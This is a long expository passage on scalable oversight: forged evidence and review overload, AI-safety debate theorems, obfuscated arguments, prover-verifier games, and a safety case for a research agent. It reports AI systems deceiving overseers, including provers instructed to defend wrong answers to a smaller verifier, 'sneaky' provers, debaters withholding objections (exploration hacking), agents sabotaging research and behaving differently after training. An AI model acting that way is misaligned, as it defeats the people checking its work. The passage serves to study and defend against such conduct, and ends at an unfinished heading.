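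Outsiders, rather than Alice, may have forged the ten papers and published them years ago, and both debaters may believe them. Bob then has no reason to object, and the judge rules for the false answer even though neither debater has lied. No penalty on the debaters can prevent this.

Publication is a weak safeguard against such errors. The website ChatAI describes a study in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share containing fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. These papers were published even though invented references are among the easiest fabrications to expose. Such references don't prove that a paper's results are false. According to 404 Media, a serious journal also had to retract a paper containing an absurd AI-generated picture of a rat's anatomy. Realistic fake data would be much harder to spot.

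Consulting more records helps only if a forger would have to fake each one separately. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a fraud in Hong Kong in which an employee joined a video meeting with several apparent colleagues and then authorised large payments. The fraudsters had fabricated the whole meeting, so what seemed to be several witnesses all came from one source.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

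When text is easy to produce, reviewers have more to read, which can weaken checking even if nobody forges anything. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, have faced both fabrication and overload. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines an AI-written report of a supposed security flaw. The report named a function that didn't exist and used an invented debugging session to support its description of a crash that never happened.

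Curl's maintainers were well placed to expose such a report, because they had the source code and could run the program. Such reports kept coming anyway, and the inequality suggests why. Curl paid rewards for real flaws, a report took almost no effort to generate, and a reporter whose claim failed lost little. When the penalty and the effort of forging are both near zero, close to 100% of false reports must be caught to make forging not worthwhile. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying the rewards, which reduced what a reporter could gain from a false claim.

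By October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, invented reports had been practically gone since the spring. Ending the rewards may have helped, but AI tools were also improving, and the two effects are hard to separate. The maintainers' new problem was that they received far more reports, though most were accurate and many came with a working demonstration of the fault. Late that month, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, counted about ten new reports a day and thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication. Each report takes hours or days to assess. On 5 November, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The service itself rated 44 of them as low in severity.

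Stenberg's slides also quote an example of this imbalance from Contrast Security, a software security company. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

Submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals publish them, have risen similarly, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that from 1 October each researcher may submit at most two papers a month and have at most three under consideration at once, as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Gault (2026) reported that arXiv's main complaint was about papers with little in them, including several carved out of one study. These low-quality papers may contain nothing false, but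 they take up volunteer moderators' time, so good papers wait days or weeks.

Overload of this kind also makes lying more attractive. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 items a month and always detect a forgery they check. With 2,000 submissions they can check half, which is just enough to deter forgery that takes no effort, if the gain from an undetected forgery equals the penalty for a detected one. With 4,000 they can check only a quarter, and forgers can expect to gain. This is true even if forgers are no more skilful than before and all the additional submissions are honest.

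A limit on submissions restores the balance, but it also restricts honest researchers. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the pace of published science to the time its volunteers can spare, and that even rejected papers count towards the limit. Curl chose to bring in more reviewers instead. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, so that anyone can help assess them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

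In May 2026, arXiv also announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear proof that they had not checked a model's output, such as references that don't exist. The research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. If a careless paper saves an author one month of work and a ban loses them the equivalent of twelve, arXiv needs to catch about 8% of such papers to deter them. Reaching that rate is fairly easy for invented references, because software can look them up, but hard for invented data.

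### What the remedies can establish

In the earlier example, researchers say in a paper that they surveyed 2,000 people. The judge wants to know whether they did, and several methods can make the answer harder to fake.

The survey company could digitally sign its data, which would stop Alice from adding respondents afterwards. But the company could sign invented data, and anyone who stole its signing key could sign a false file. *The Generative AI Paradox* adds that someone may tamper with a recording device before it signs anything, and that files often lose their provenance data when people share them. Most existing material is unsigned, so a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery. Signing can make the judge more confident in some records, but it cannot help her tell which unsigned ones are genuine.

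The judge could store her own copy of the literature before the dispute begins, or just a short digital fingerprint of each paper, and use it to tell whether Alice has altered a paper since. This works as long as neither debater can change what she stored. It doesn't protect her from papers that were already false, and it doesn't cover anything published later. Curl's source code is an unusually good record because the dispute is about the code itself. If a report claims a flaw in a function that isn't in the code, the report must be false.

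Repeating the survey doesn't rely on the old record, so forgeries in the literature can't affect the result. But a repeat shows whether the finding holds now, which is slightly different from whether the original authors interviewed 2,000 people. It can also fail by chance. Suppose a new survey has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the judge treats failure as proof of lying. If a debater gains 1 when the repeat succeeds and loses 9 when it fails, an honest debater who presents a true result loses 1 on average and would do better to withhold it.

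Claims about software are easier to retest, and AI has reduced the work involved. Stenberg recalls that demonstrating a flaw used to be a difficult part of reporting it and now takes "a prompt or two". A maintainer can run the demonstration and see whether the program fails. AI does much less to reduce the cost of interviewing 2,000 people.

Finally, the judge could audit a random sample by contacting 20 of the 2,000 respondents. If Alice invented half of the 2,000, the judge has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing all the invented ones. If Alice invented only 5%, that chance is 36%. The judge must also find the contact details without Alice's help, or Alice could answer for the people she invented, much as the Hong Kong fraudsters impersonated the employee's colleagues. The audit is therefore only as reliable as the records the judge uses. If lying carries a penalty, a few laborious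 checks can deter lies about many claims, and some debate protocols sample the steps of a long argument for a similar reason.

### Rejecting genuine evidence

A judge who knows how easy forgery has become may start to reject real evidence. *The Generative AI Paradox* calls this error cynicism and the opposite error, accepting fake evidence, credulity. It warns that people can exploit cynicism by dismissing authentic evidence against them as fake.

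Software for detecting forgeries can encourage this error. Suppose a detector flags 90% of forged items and 10% of genuine ones, and 50 of the judge's 1,000 items are forged. If she discards everything it flags, she throws out 45 forgeries and 95 genuine items, or about two genuine items for every forgery. If 500 of the items were forged, it would flag 450 forgeries and only 50 genuine items. Whether she should discard flagged items therefore depends on both how common forgeries are and how good the detector is.

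Curl's maintainers had to decide whether to reject evidence because of its source. People urged Stenberg, one of the maintainers, to ignore reports made with AI. He refused because the reports described real flaws, and ignoring them would leave users at risk. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the preceding months involved AI to some extent, so a ban on such reports would have excluded them all.

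In a debate, Bob has an incentive to call Alice's evidence fake whether or not it is. If the judge always believes him, Alice's genuine papers have no effect and the judge has only unsupported claims to go on. If the judge always ignores him, she accepts Alice's forgeries. The judge can discourage false accusations as she does other lies, by checking some of them and imposing a penalty beyond losing the debate. She also needs Bob's accusations to be specific, because she can quickly check whether a named function exists, but a general complaint that a report looks artificial gives her nothing to check.

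## Refuting false arguments: what the debate theorems require

Bob can make a specific accusation only if he can find the flaw in Alice's case. Several theorems establish when an honest debater can do this and how much the judge must then check herself. These theorems build on the work of Irving and colleagues, whose central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

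### From a disagreement to a single step

The argument for the claim has four premises:

1. If Alice's answer is false, any set of steps that would imply it includes at least one false step.
2. Bob can tell which step is false, and he challenges it.
3. Alice has to defend the challenged step with simpler steps. After a limited number of rounds, the debaters disagree about something simple enough for the judge to check.
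4. The judge checks that last step correctly.

If all four premises hold, Alice loses whenever she lies. She wins when she tells the truth, because Bob has no false step to point to. Irving and colleagues also hope that training will reach this outcome and stay there, and that the debaters will end up about as capable as models trained without debate, but the four premises don't imply either result.

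Counting prime numbers shows how the process works. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so if hers add up to 78,499, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits that half in two, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime and check that each pair of figures adds up to the total Alice gave for the range she split. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about all the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would take about 1,000 rounds.

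Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. (Reasonable here means polynomial, or growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.) The judge needs only polynomial time. If she could do no more than check a written proof from one adviser, she could settle only the problems in NP, a class that researchers believe to be much smaller. The proof describes a debate about a question q by a formula:

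∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can open with a statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies, she can answer with a statement x₃, and so on, until the judge's check H comes out in her favour.

The words "whatever Bob replies" cover every possible fabrication. The liar in this theorem already has unlimited computing power and can write anything without effort, so making fabrication easier doesn't weaken the theorem. This doesn't contradict the earlier argument that the judge learns nothing from statements that take no effort to make. In that argument she knew nothing about the case beyond the transcript, whereas here she makes a check of her own, and the result of that check depends on the facts.

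The theorem instead relies on Bob to find the false step and on the judge to check the last one. To know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, Bob needs the true counts, and for primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ operations, far more than any computer could perform. The judge's task can also be hard. A dispute over a long mathematical proof might end in an inference about concepts she doesn't know, and she would have to judge its logic without understanding its terms. If the last step depends on a document, she must also consider whether it was forged.

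### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics problems in which both the debaters and the judges were people. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the researchers made both sides commit to explicit claims. Dishonest debaters also changed what they meant by a word partway through, so the researchers added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent that has seen only an earlier part of the debate. But they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments made of many plausible steps in which neither debater can efficiently find the flaw.

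Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for her conclusion to follow, and exactly one is false. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong but not where the error is. If the judge checks ten steps at random, she has a 1% chance of finding it. Now suppose every step is true and Bob is lying. He can still claim there is an error somewhere, and the ten steps the judge checks will all be true. If she starts out 50% confident that Alice is right, finding ten true steps should raise that to only 50.3%.

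Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Alice claims it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of those last two claims must be false, but Bob could reliably say which only if he could factor the number, and no known method does that quickly on an ordinary computer. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, since Bob could explain to the judge why the error is so hard to find. In the physics debates, they saw no such way to distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones, because honest arguments were also long and one mistake could ruin them too.

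Alice can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. She picks a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She asserts it, argues that it supports her answer, and repeats this with more subclaims. Eventually she is either defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to prove whatever she likes. She can do this without forging documents or inventing data. A language model can write 1,000 such steps for almost nothing, and Bob then has to search them for the flaw.

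Bob can know the answer and still not find the error. An experienced physicist, for example, may use concepts learned from many similar problems to see at once that an answer is wrong. But those concepts may not help find the error in an argument that takes a completely different route, and the physicist may be unable to explain them to a lay judge in simple steps.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only where a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it. If 100 steps of a 1,000-step argument have to be false for its conclusion to fail, ten random checks have about a 65% chance of finding a false step. Barnes and Christiano had hoped debate would reach PSPACE and beyond, but they now expected it to reach only MA for debaters with realistic computing power. MA is the class of problems whose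 answers have a proof of manageable length that a judge can check with the help of random sampling. They also thought many important decisions had no argument that was short or robust enough.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes refutation practical by requiring Alice to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob checks every step and names one he thinks is false. The judge checks only that step, even if the argument has 1,000.

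The method is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater does little more work than it would take to carry out the reasoning once, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

The theorem treats human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the debaters and the judge can consult but not look inside. Bob consults it by predicting what a person would say about each step, and the judge by asking a real person. Many classical results about checking a single prover fail when the reasoning depends on an oracle, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues get round this by making two provers compete. (Single-prover methods for some of these problems have since appeared in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026).)

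Another version of the protocol allows for people judging the same question differently. In one example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves a study out of her analysis and says a person would have a 75% chance of finding a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of judgements here grows with K², where K measures how much a small error in such probabilities can change the final answer.

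That number does not depend on the argument's length, but it can still be very large. Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle the one disputed step. This figure comes from a mathematical proof, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer.

The more basic limitation is that people have to write and read the whole argument. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to explain why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An AI system may also reach its answer by a computation that can't be written out at a manageable length in steps a person could follow.

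### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, again follows a single line of argument. Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. The more probability he gives to Alice's answer, the larger her initial reward on average.
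2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the question into a few subclaims that together determine the answer.
3. Bob estimates the probability of every combination of true and false subclaims. His estimates imply a new probability for the original question.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
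5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, each part into ten smaller ones, and each of those into ten steps. All 1,000 steps must be true for the claim to hold, and Bob knows only that exactly one is false. He gives the claim a probability of 0%, each of the ten parts 90%, each smaller part 99%, and each step 99.9%. These estimates are consistent with one another, so Alice gains nothing in the early rounds. In the last round, a person examines the step she has chosen. It is true 99.9% of the time, in which case Bob's estimate was 0.001 too low. The rest of the time it is false, and his estimate was 0.999 too high. Whether Alice predicts that his estimate is too low or too high, her average gain is zero.

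Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are true and Bob dishonestly gives the same estimates. Alice knows that he is wrong, but in the last round she can show an error of at most 0.001. The protocol can therefore do little to help establish a true claim when the only argument for it is fragile.

Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. If each subclaim has a 10% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is always wrong. If a conclusion needs only a majority of papers and two thirds support it, ρ is about 4. The available rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so Bob loses more when an early false estimate is exposed than he gained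 from it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice secures a certain average reward, whatever Bob does, if her argument is stable and she can answer its subclaims. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward roughly in proportion to her accuracy. If she answers correctly 60% of the time, he can hold her to about 60% of what an honest Alice could secure. The second result doesn't assume stability, so unstable arguments make the protocol less useful but don't help a dishonest Alice.

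Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's, which makes this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. A developer would therefore have to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can't use it to determine who is right in a particular debate.

Bob could need a prohibitive amount of computation. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and a 90-digit number for 99 papers. Alice would have to divide the literature into small groups to keep q small, and the resulting argument might be less stable.

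The proof also doesn't provide a way to find Bob's strategy. Its procedure for constructing the strategy uses the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody could run it. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training has to find him. The first version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the researchers later corrected by changing the definition of stability.

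### Choosing a subclaim at random

Li and colleagues later published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and she has to defend her answer in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks Alice's answer to the current subclaim, and she wins if it is correct.

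In the dispute over 99 papers, Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, are correct and support the claim. If the true number is below 50, at least 17 of her 66 papers don't count, so Bob has about a 1/4 chance of exposing a false answer by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one makes her wrong. Bob has as little as a 1/50 chance of finding it by checking one paper at random, and can be certain of finding it only if he checks all 50.

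| Papers Alice lists | Fewest bad papers if she is wrong | Chance that one pick finds a bad paper | Independent picks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 149 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 26 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 15 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 11 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 7 |

In this example all the listed papers matter equally, but in other arguments Bob should pick some subclaims more often than others. He gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ, so that the weights in any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion add up to at least 1. Of all the weightings that satisfy this condition, he uses the one with the smallest total,

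ρ = min Σ tᵢ,

and picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false answers are such a set. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The quantity ρ is known as fractional block sensitivity, and it is the same number as in the definition of stability. With 66 papers, each has a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. With 50 papers, each has a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. The rules set a limit on ρ, and Alice loses if her argument exceeds it.

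Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, so Alice gains nothing by hiding a flaw where neither of them can find it. If a debate has d rounds, Bob's chance of ending on a false answer is at least 1/ρᵈ, so he needs to run on the order of ρᵈ debates. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that chance is at least 1/64, and about 190 debates are enough to catch a false claim 95% of the time. By comparison, if each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean checking 970,299 items.

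Honesty is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every debate against any Bob. A Bob who follows the rules has at least the stated chance of catching any Alice who is wrong. Both guarantees hold for each individual question. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training than one in which Bob must tailor his strategy to Alice's.

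However, a single debate gives Alice only a weak incentive to be honest. In the three-round example, a lying Alice might win 63 debates out of 64. To make lying unattractive, the developer would have to judge her on many debates at once or add a large penalty for being caught. Requiring Alice to win every debate would also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims, an honest Alice would fail to win all 190 debates about 85% of the time. Using several judges would reduce random errors, but not errors they all share.

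The limit on sensitivity also excludes some true answers. With a limit of 4, Alice can safely say that the literature supports the claim only if at least 66 papers do, and can safely deny this only if at most 33 do. Between those numbers, she has no honest argument that the rules allow. Li and colleagues regard this as reasonable, because a conclusion that depends on all of 50 uncertain judgements deserves suspicion. But a mathematical proof also depends on every step, and it can still be reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and keeping debate for less exact evidence.

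Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid the ρᵈ requirement if it treats human judgement as an oracle. In the example with three rounds, Bob and the judge must consult human judgement at least 58 times between them to be right 95% of the time, even if they can see the whole argument. This count includes Bob's predictions of what a person would say, so the result is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks one step but Bob checks them all. To do better, a protocol would have to exploit some known structure in human judgement, or perhaps the limits on what Alice can compute.

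### How little the judge needs to read

The judge's own share of the work can be remarkably small. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits of a debate she has to read. Suppose that settling the question takes a computation of s elementary logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads its number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then its result and two inputs, for a total of

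log₂ s + 3.

A computation with a million operations requires 23 bits, and one with a trillion requires 43. The paper proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. No protocol can use far fewer bits if the answer depends on every part of the question.

Most of these 23 or 43 bits spell out the location that Bob has chosen, and the judge then checks one operation rather than making 23 or 43 separate human judgements. The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can find the right location. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few bits would be enough with realistic debaters.

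### From a sound game to a safe system

Even a perfect theorem about a debate game would not show that a model trained on the game is safe. Buhl and colleagues examined what else a developer would have to establish. They imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. They sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It has four main claims:

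1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The debate theorems mainly support the second claim, but don't fully establish it. They show that a short debate can reach roughly the same verdict as an exhaustive one, in which the debaters develop every possible argument and people judge every end point. But the exhaustive debate might get the answer wrong. Some truths, such as which research project is most promising, may rest on experience that nobody can break down into steps. Alice might also use a word in one sense in one subclaim and another sense elsewhere, so that each subclaim is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Cross-examination can expose this,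 but prover-estimator debate has no such safeguard.

As for the first claim, a theorem can describe an equilibrium without showing that training reaches it. Training may get stuck at a point where small changes no longer help either debater, though a large change would. A debater may also deliberately avoid successful strategies, which is called exploration hacking. One test Buhl and colleagues propose is to stop training Alice and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the debaters had already found the best strategies. But if Bob was deliberately withholding good objections, he might go on doing so, and Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to rule this out.

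The third claim is in doubt because an agent may meet new kinds of questions after training, or behave differently once it can tell that training is over. The proposed remedy is to debate its answers and actions for as long as it is in use, and to keep retraining it on the results. The developer would then lose the saving from ending the debates after training.

The fourth claim depends on what the agent is able to do. If it takes 10,000 actions in a project and at most 0.1% of them are bad, it can still take ten bad actions, and it may choose the ten that do the most damage. This is tolerable only if serious sabotage would take more than ten. Buhl and colleagues therefore confine the agent to an offline data centre, reset the data centre after each project, and put the final paper through several debates. An error rate of 0.1% would provide little reassurance if one action could be catastrophic.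 A paper can also mislead its readers without containing any false statements.

Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the techniques of the time could not support a strong safety case. Li and colleagues have since published a protocol that strengthens the second claim, because its guarantee covers each question and not just the average. The protocol may also strengthen the first claim, if dominant strategies are easier to learn. The third and fourth claims are as uncertain as before.

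## One prover instead of two: prover-verifier games and interactive proofs

Debate relies on Bob to point out flaws in Alice's case. If he withholds a good objection, can't find one, or wants the same wrong verdict as Alice, nobody warns the judge. Some researchers therefore drop the second debater and ask what a judge can learn from Alice alone. In this setting, Alice is the prover and the judge is the verifier.

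A verifier can learn from a single prover, Alice, by carrying out a check whose result Alice doesn't control. This seems to conflict with the theory of cheap talk, in which a judge learns nothing from a consultant, but that result applies when the judge has only the consultant's word to go on.

### Completeness and soundness

A proof system offers two guarantees. Completeness means that for every true claim, some prover can convince the verifier. Soundness means that for every false claim, no prover can convince her, except with some small probability δ:

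- if the claim is true, there is a prover P for which Pr[the verifier accepts] = 1;
- if the claim is false, then for every prover P, Pr[the verifier accepts] ≤ δ.

Completeness needs only one good prover, but soundness covers all of them, including provers that can fabricate anything for nothing.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of multiplying two tables of numbers. Suppose Alice says that the product of tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, is C. Working this out directly takes about a billion multiplications. The verifier instead tosses 1,000 coins to get a random list r of zeros and ones, and tests whether

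A(Br) = Cr,

which takes about three million. If even one entry of C is wrong, the test fails at least half the time. To see why, suppose the verifier has tossed every coin except the one for the wrong entry's column. The last coin changes the difference between the two sides in that entry's row, so the sides can't agree for both heads and tails.

A false table has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 tests, each with fresh coin flips, however Alice produced it. Easier fabrication doesn't weaken this bound, but it lets Alice make more attempts. If she could submit a million false tables, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 61%. Doubling the number of tests to 40 would double the verifier's work on each table and bring that chance back down to about one in a million. Alice would need about a million times as many attempts to offset the extra tests.

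The guarantee holds only if the numbers in A and B are genuine and Alice settles on C before she sees the coin tosses.

Mathematicians can prove soundness for a fixed test like this one. When the verifier is a neural network that has learned which arguments to accept, researchers usually estimate soundness from the provers it has been run against.

### Training a prover to be checkable

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a prover and a verifier together. The prover always argues for "yes", and the verifier tries to give the right answer. One task was to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the location of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If there was no plus, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it.

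The outcome depends on which player chooses its strategy first. Suppose half the images contain a plus, and the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover goes first and sends informative messages, the verifier might learn to give "yes" a probability of 99% when there is a plus and 1% when there is not, so the prover's average loss is about 2.3. If the messages carry no information, the verifier stays at 50% and the loss is only 0.69. A prover that goes first therefore does best by sending uninformative messages, which Anil and colleagues call flooding the zone.

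If the verifier chooses its strategy first, before seeing the particular problem, it can commit to accepting only a location that really shows a plus. The prover can then do no better than to send the right location whenever there is one. Anil and colleagues proved that with this order of play, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If both sides choose at the same time, a sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover, as in cheap talk.

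To test what the verifier had learned, the researchers froze it and searched directly for messages that would persuade it. The protocol still worked, but verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive because their training had never required them to check anything.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the idea to school mathematics. They used models from the GPT-4 family that are now far behind the best. A single prover played two roles, earning reward for convincing correct solutions in its helpful role and for convincing wrong ones in its sneaky role. In each round, a smaller verifier model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones using examples from earlier rounds, and then the prover trained against it.

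Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People judging the solutions under time pressure also became more accurate on the helpful prover's work, so completeness improved for human verifiers. Training the prover to write solutions that a small model could check therefore made them clearer to people too. But soundness got worse for human verifiers, because the sneaky prover's errors grew subtler and the same people became less accurate on its work.

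Kirchner and colleagues required soundness only against provers from the same model family, and tested it with a limited set of attacks. Their method also needs the correct answers during training, to teach the verifier and to decide which solutions fit which role.

Kirchner and colleagues found that training a prover to write clearer solutions made it less accurate, a loss they call the legibility tax. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 80% for the prover trained only on correctness and 60% for the one trained to be clear.

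Kim and Lee's remedy is to separate solving from explaining. They train a solver only for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form the verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer, and its task is to make a wrong one convincing.

On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the solver with a translator 56.9%. A prover that Kim and Lee trained with a version of the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time. Some of that gap may instead be because the ordinary prover had no space to work out the answer before writing its proof. Kim and Lee also used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

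A translator that keeps the solver's answers also keeps the solver's mistakes. In this experiment, the answer it had to explain was wrong 43% of the time, so the method is useful only if the verifier rejects those explanations. Kim and Lee penalise the translator in training for making a wrong answer convincing, which again requires the developer to know the right answer.

### A verifier faced with deliberate lies

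Zhang and colleagues tested how well a verifier without special training resists a prover that lies on purpose. They used a protocol from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The prover answers a multiple-choice question and lists a few claims in support. The verifier can accept, reject, or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was the verifier. The test set was the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond.

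The researchers gave the prover the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. In the naive condition, the verifier accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. In the strategic condition, they also told the prover that its verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. The verifier then accepted 18, an increase that could be due to chance. The table compares these results with ordinary runs, in which the prover gave its own answer. It counts answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed.

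| Test | Prover and verifier | Prover's first answer | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Deliberately wrong, naive | 12 of 198 (6.1%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Deliberately wrong, strategic | 18 of 198 (9.1%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Honest mistake | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Correct | 101 of 151 (67%) |
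| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Honest mistake | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Correct | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Honest mistake | 110 of 298 (37%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, the verifier accepted a larger share of honest mistakes than of lies, probably because the prover makes honest mistakes mostly on hard questions, where the verifier is weak too, but lied on all 198 questions, including the easy ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, Haiku accepted mistaken answers at least as often as correct ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right.

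Zhang and colleagues don't treat 9.1% as a limit on what a dishonest prover could achieve. They tried two sets of instructions, and neither prover had trained against this verifier. Such training might have uncovered arguments that worked far more often. The figure is also an average over 198 questions, while soundness has to hold for each false claim. A prover that could choose when to lie would pick the questions where the verifier is easiest to fool. Sedoc and colleagues likewise say that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over to ordinary language models, which can miss errors and reject good arguments.

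Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every prover, but it requires checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim. Suppose Alice says that a conference schedule meets all 100 of its requirements, such as never putting one speaker in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks any requirement, an organiser who picks one at random to check has at least a 1% chance of picking a broken one, whatever Alice says. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, they need 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. Random checks are inefficient here because a single broken requirement makes the claim false.

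### Sampling the oracle's answers

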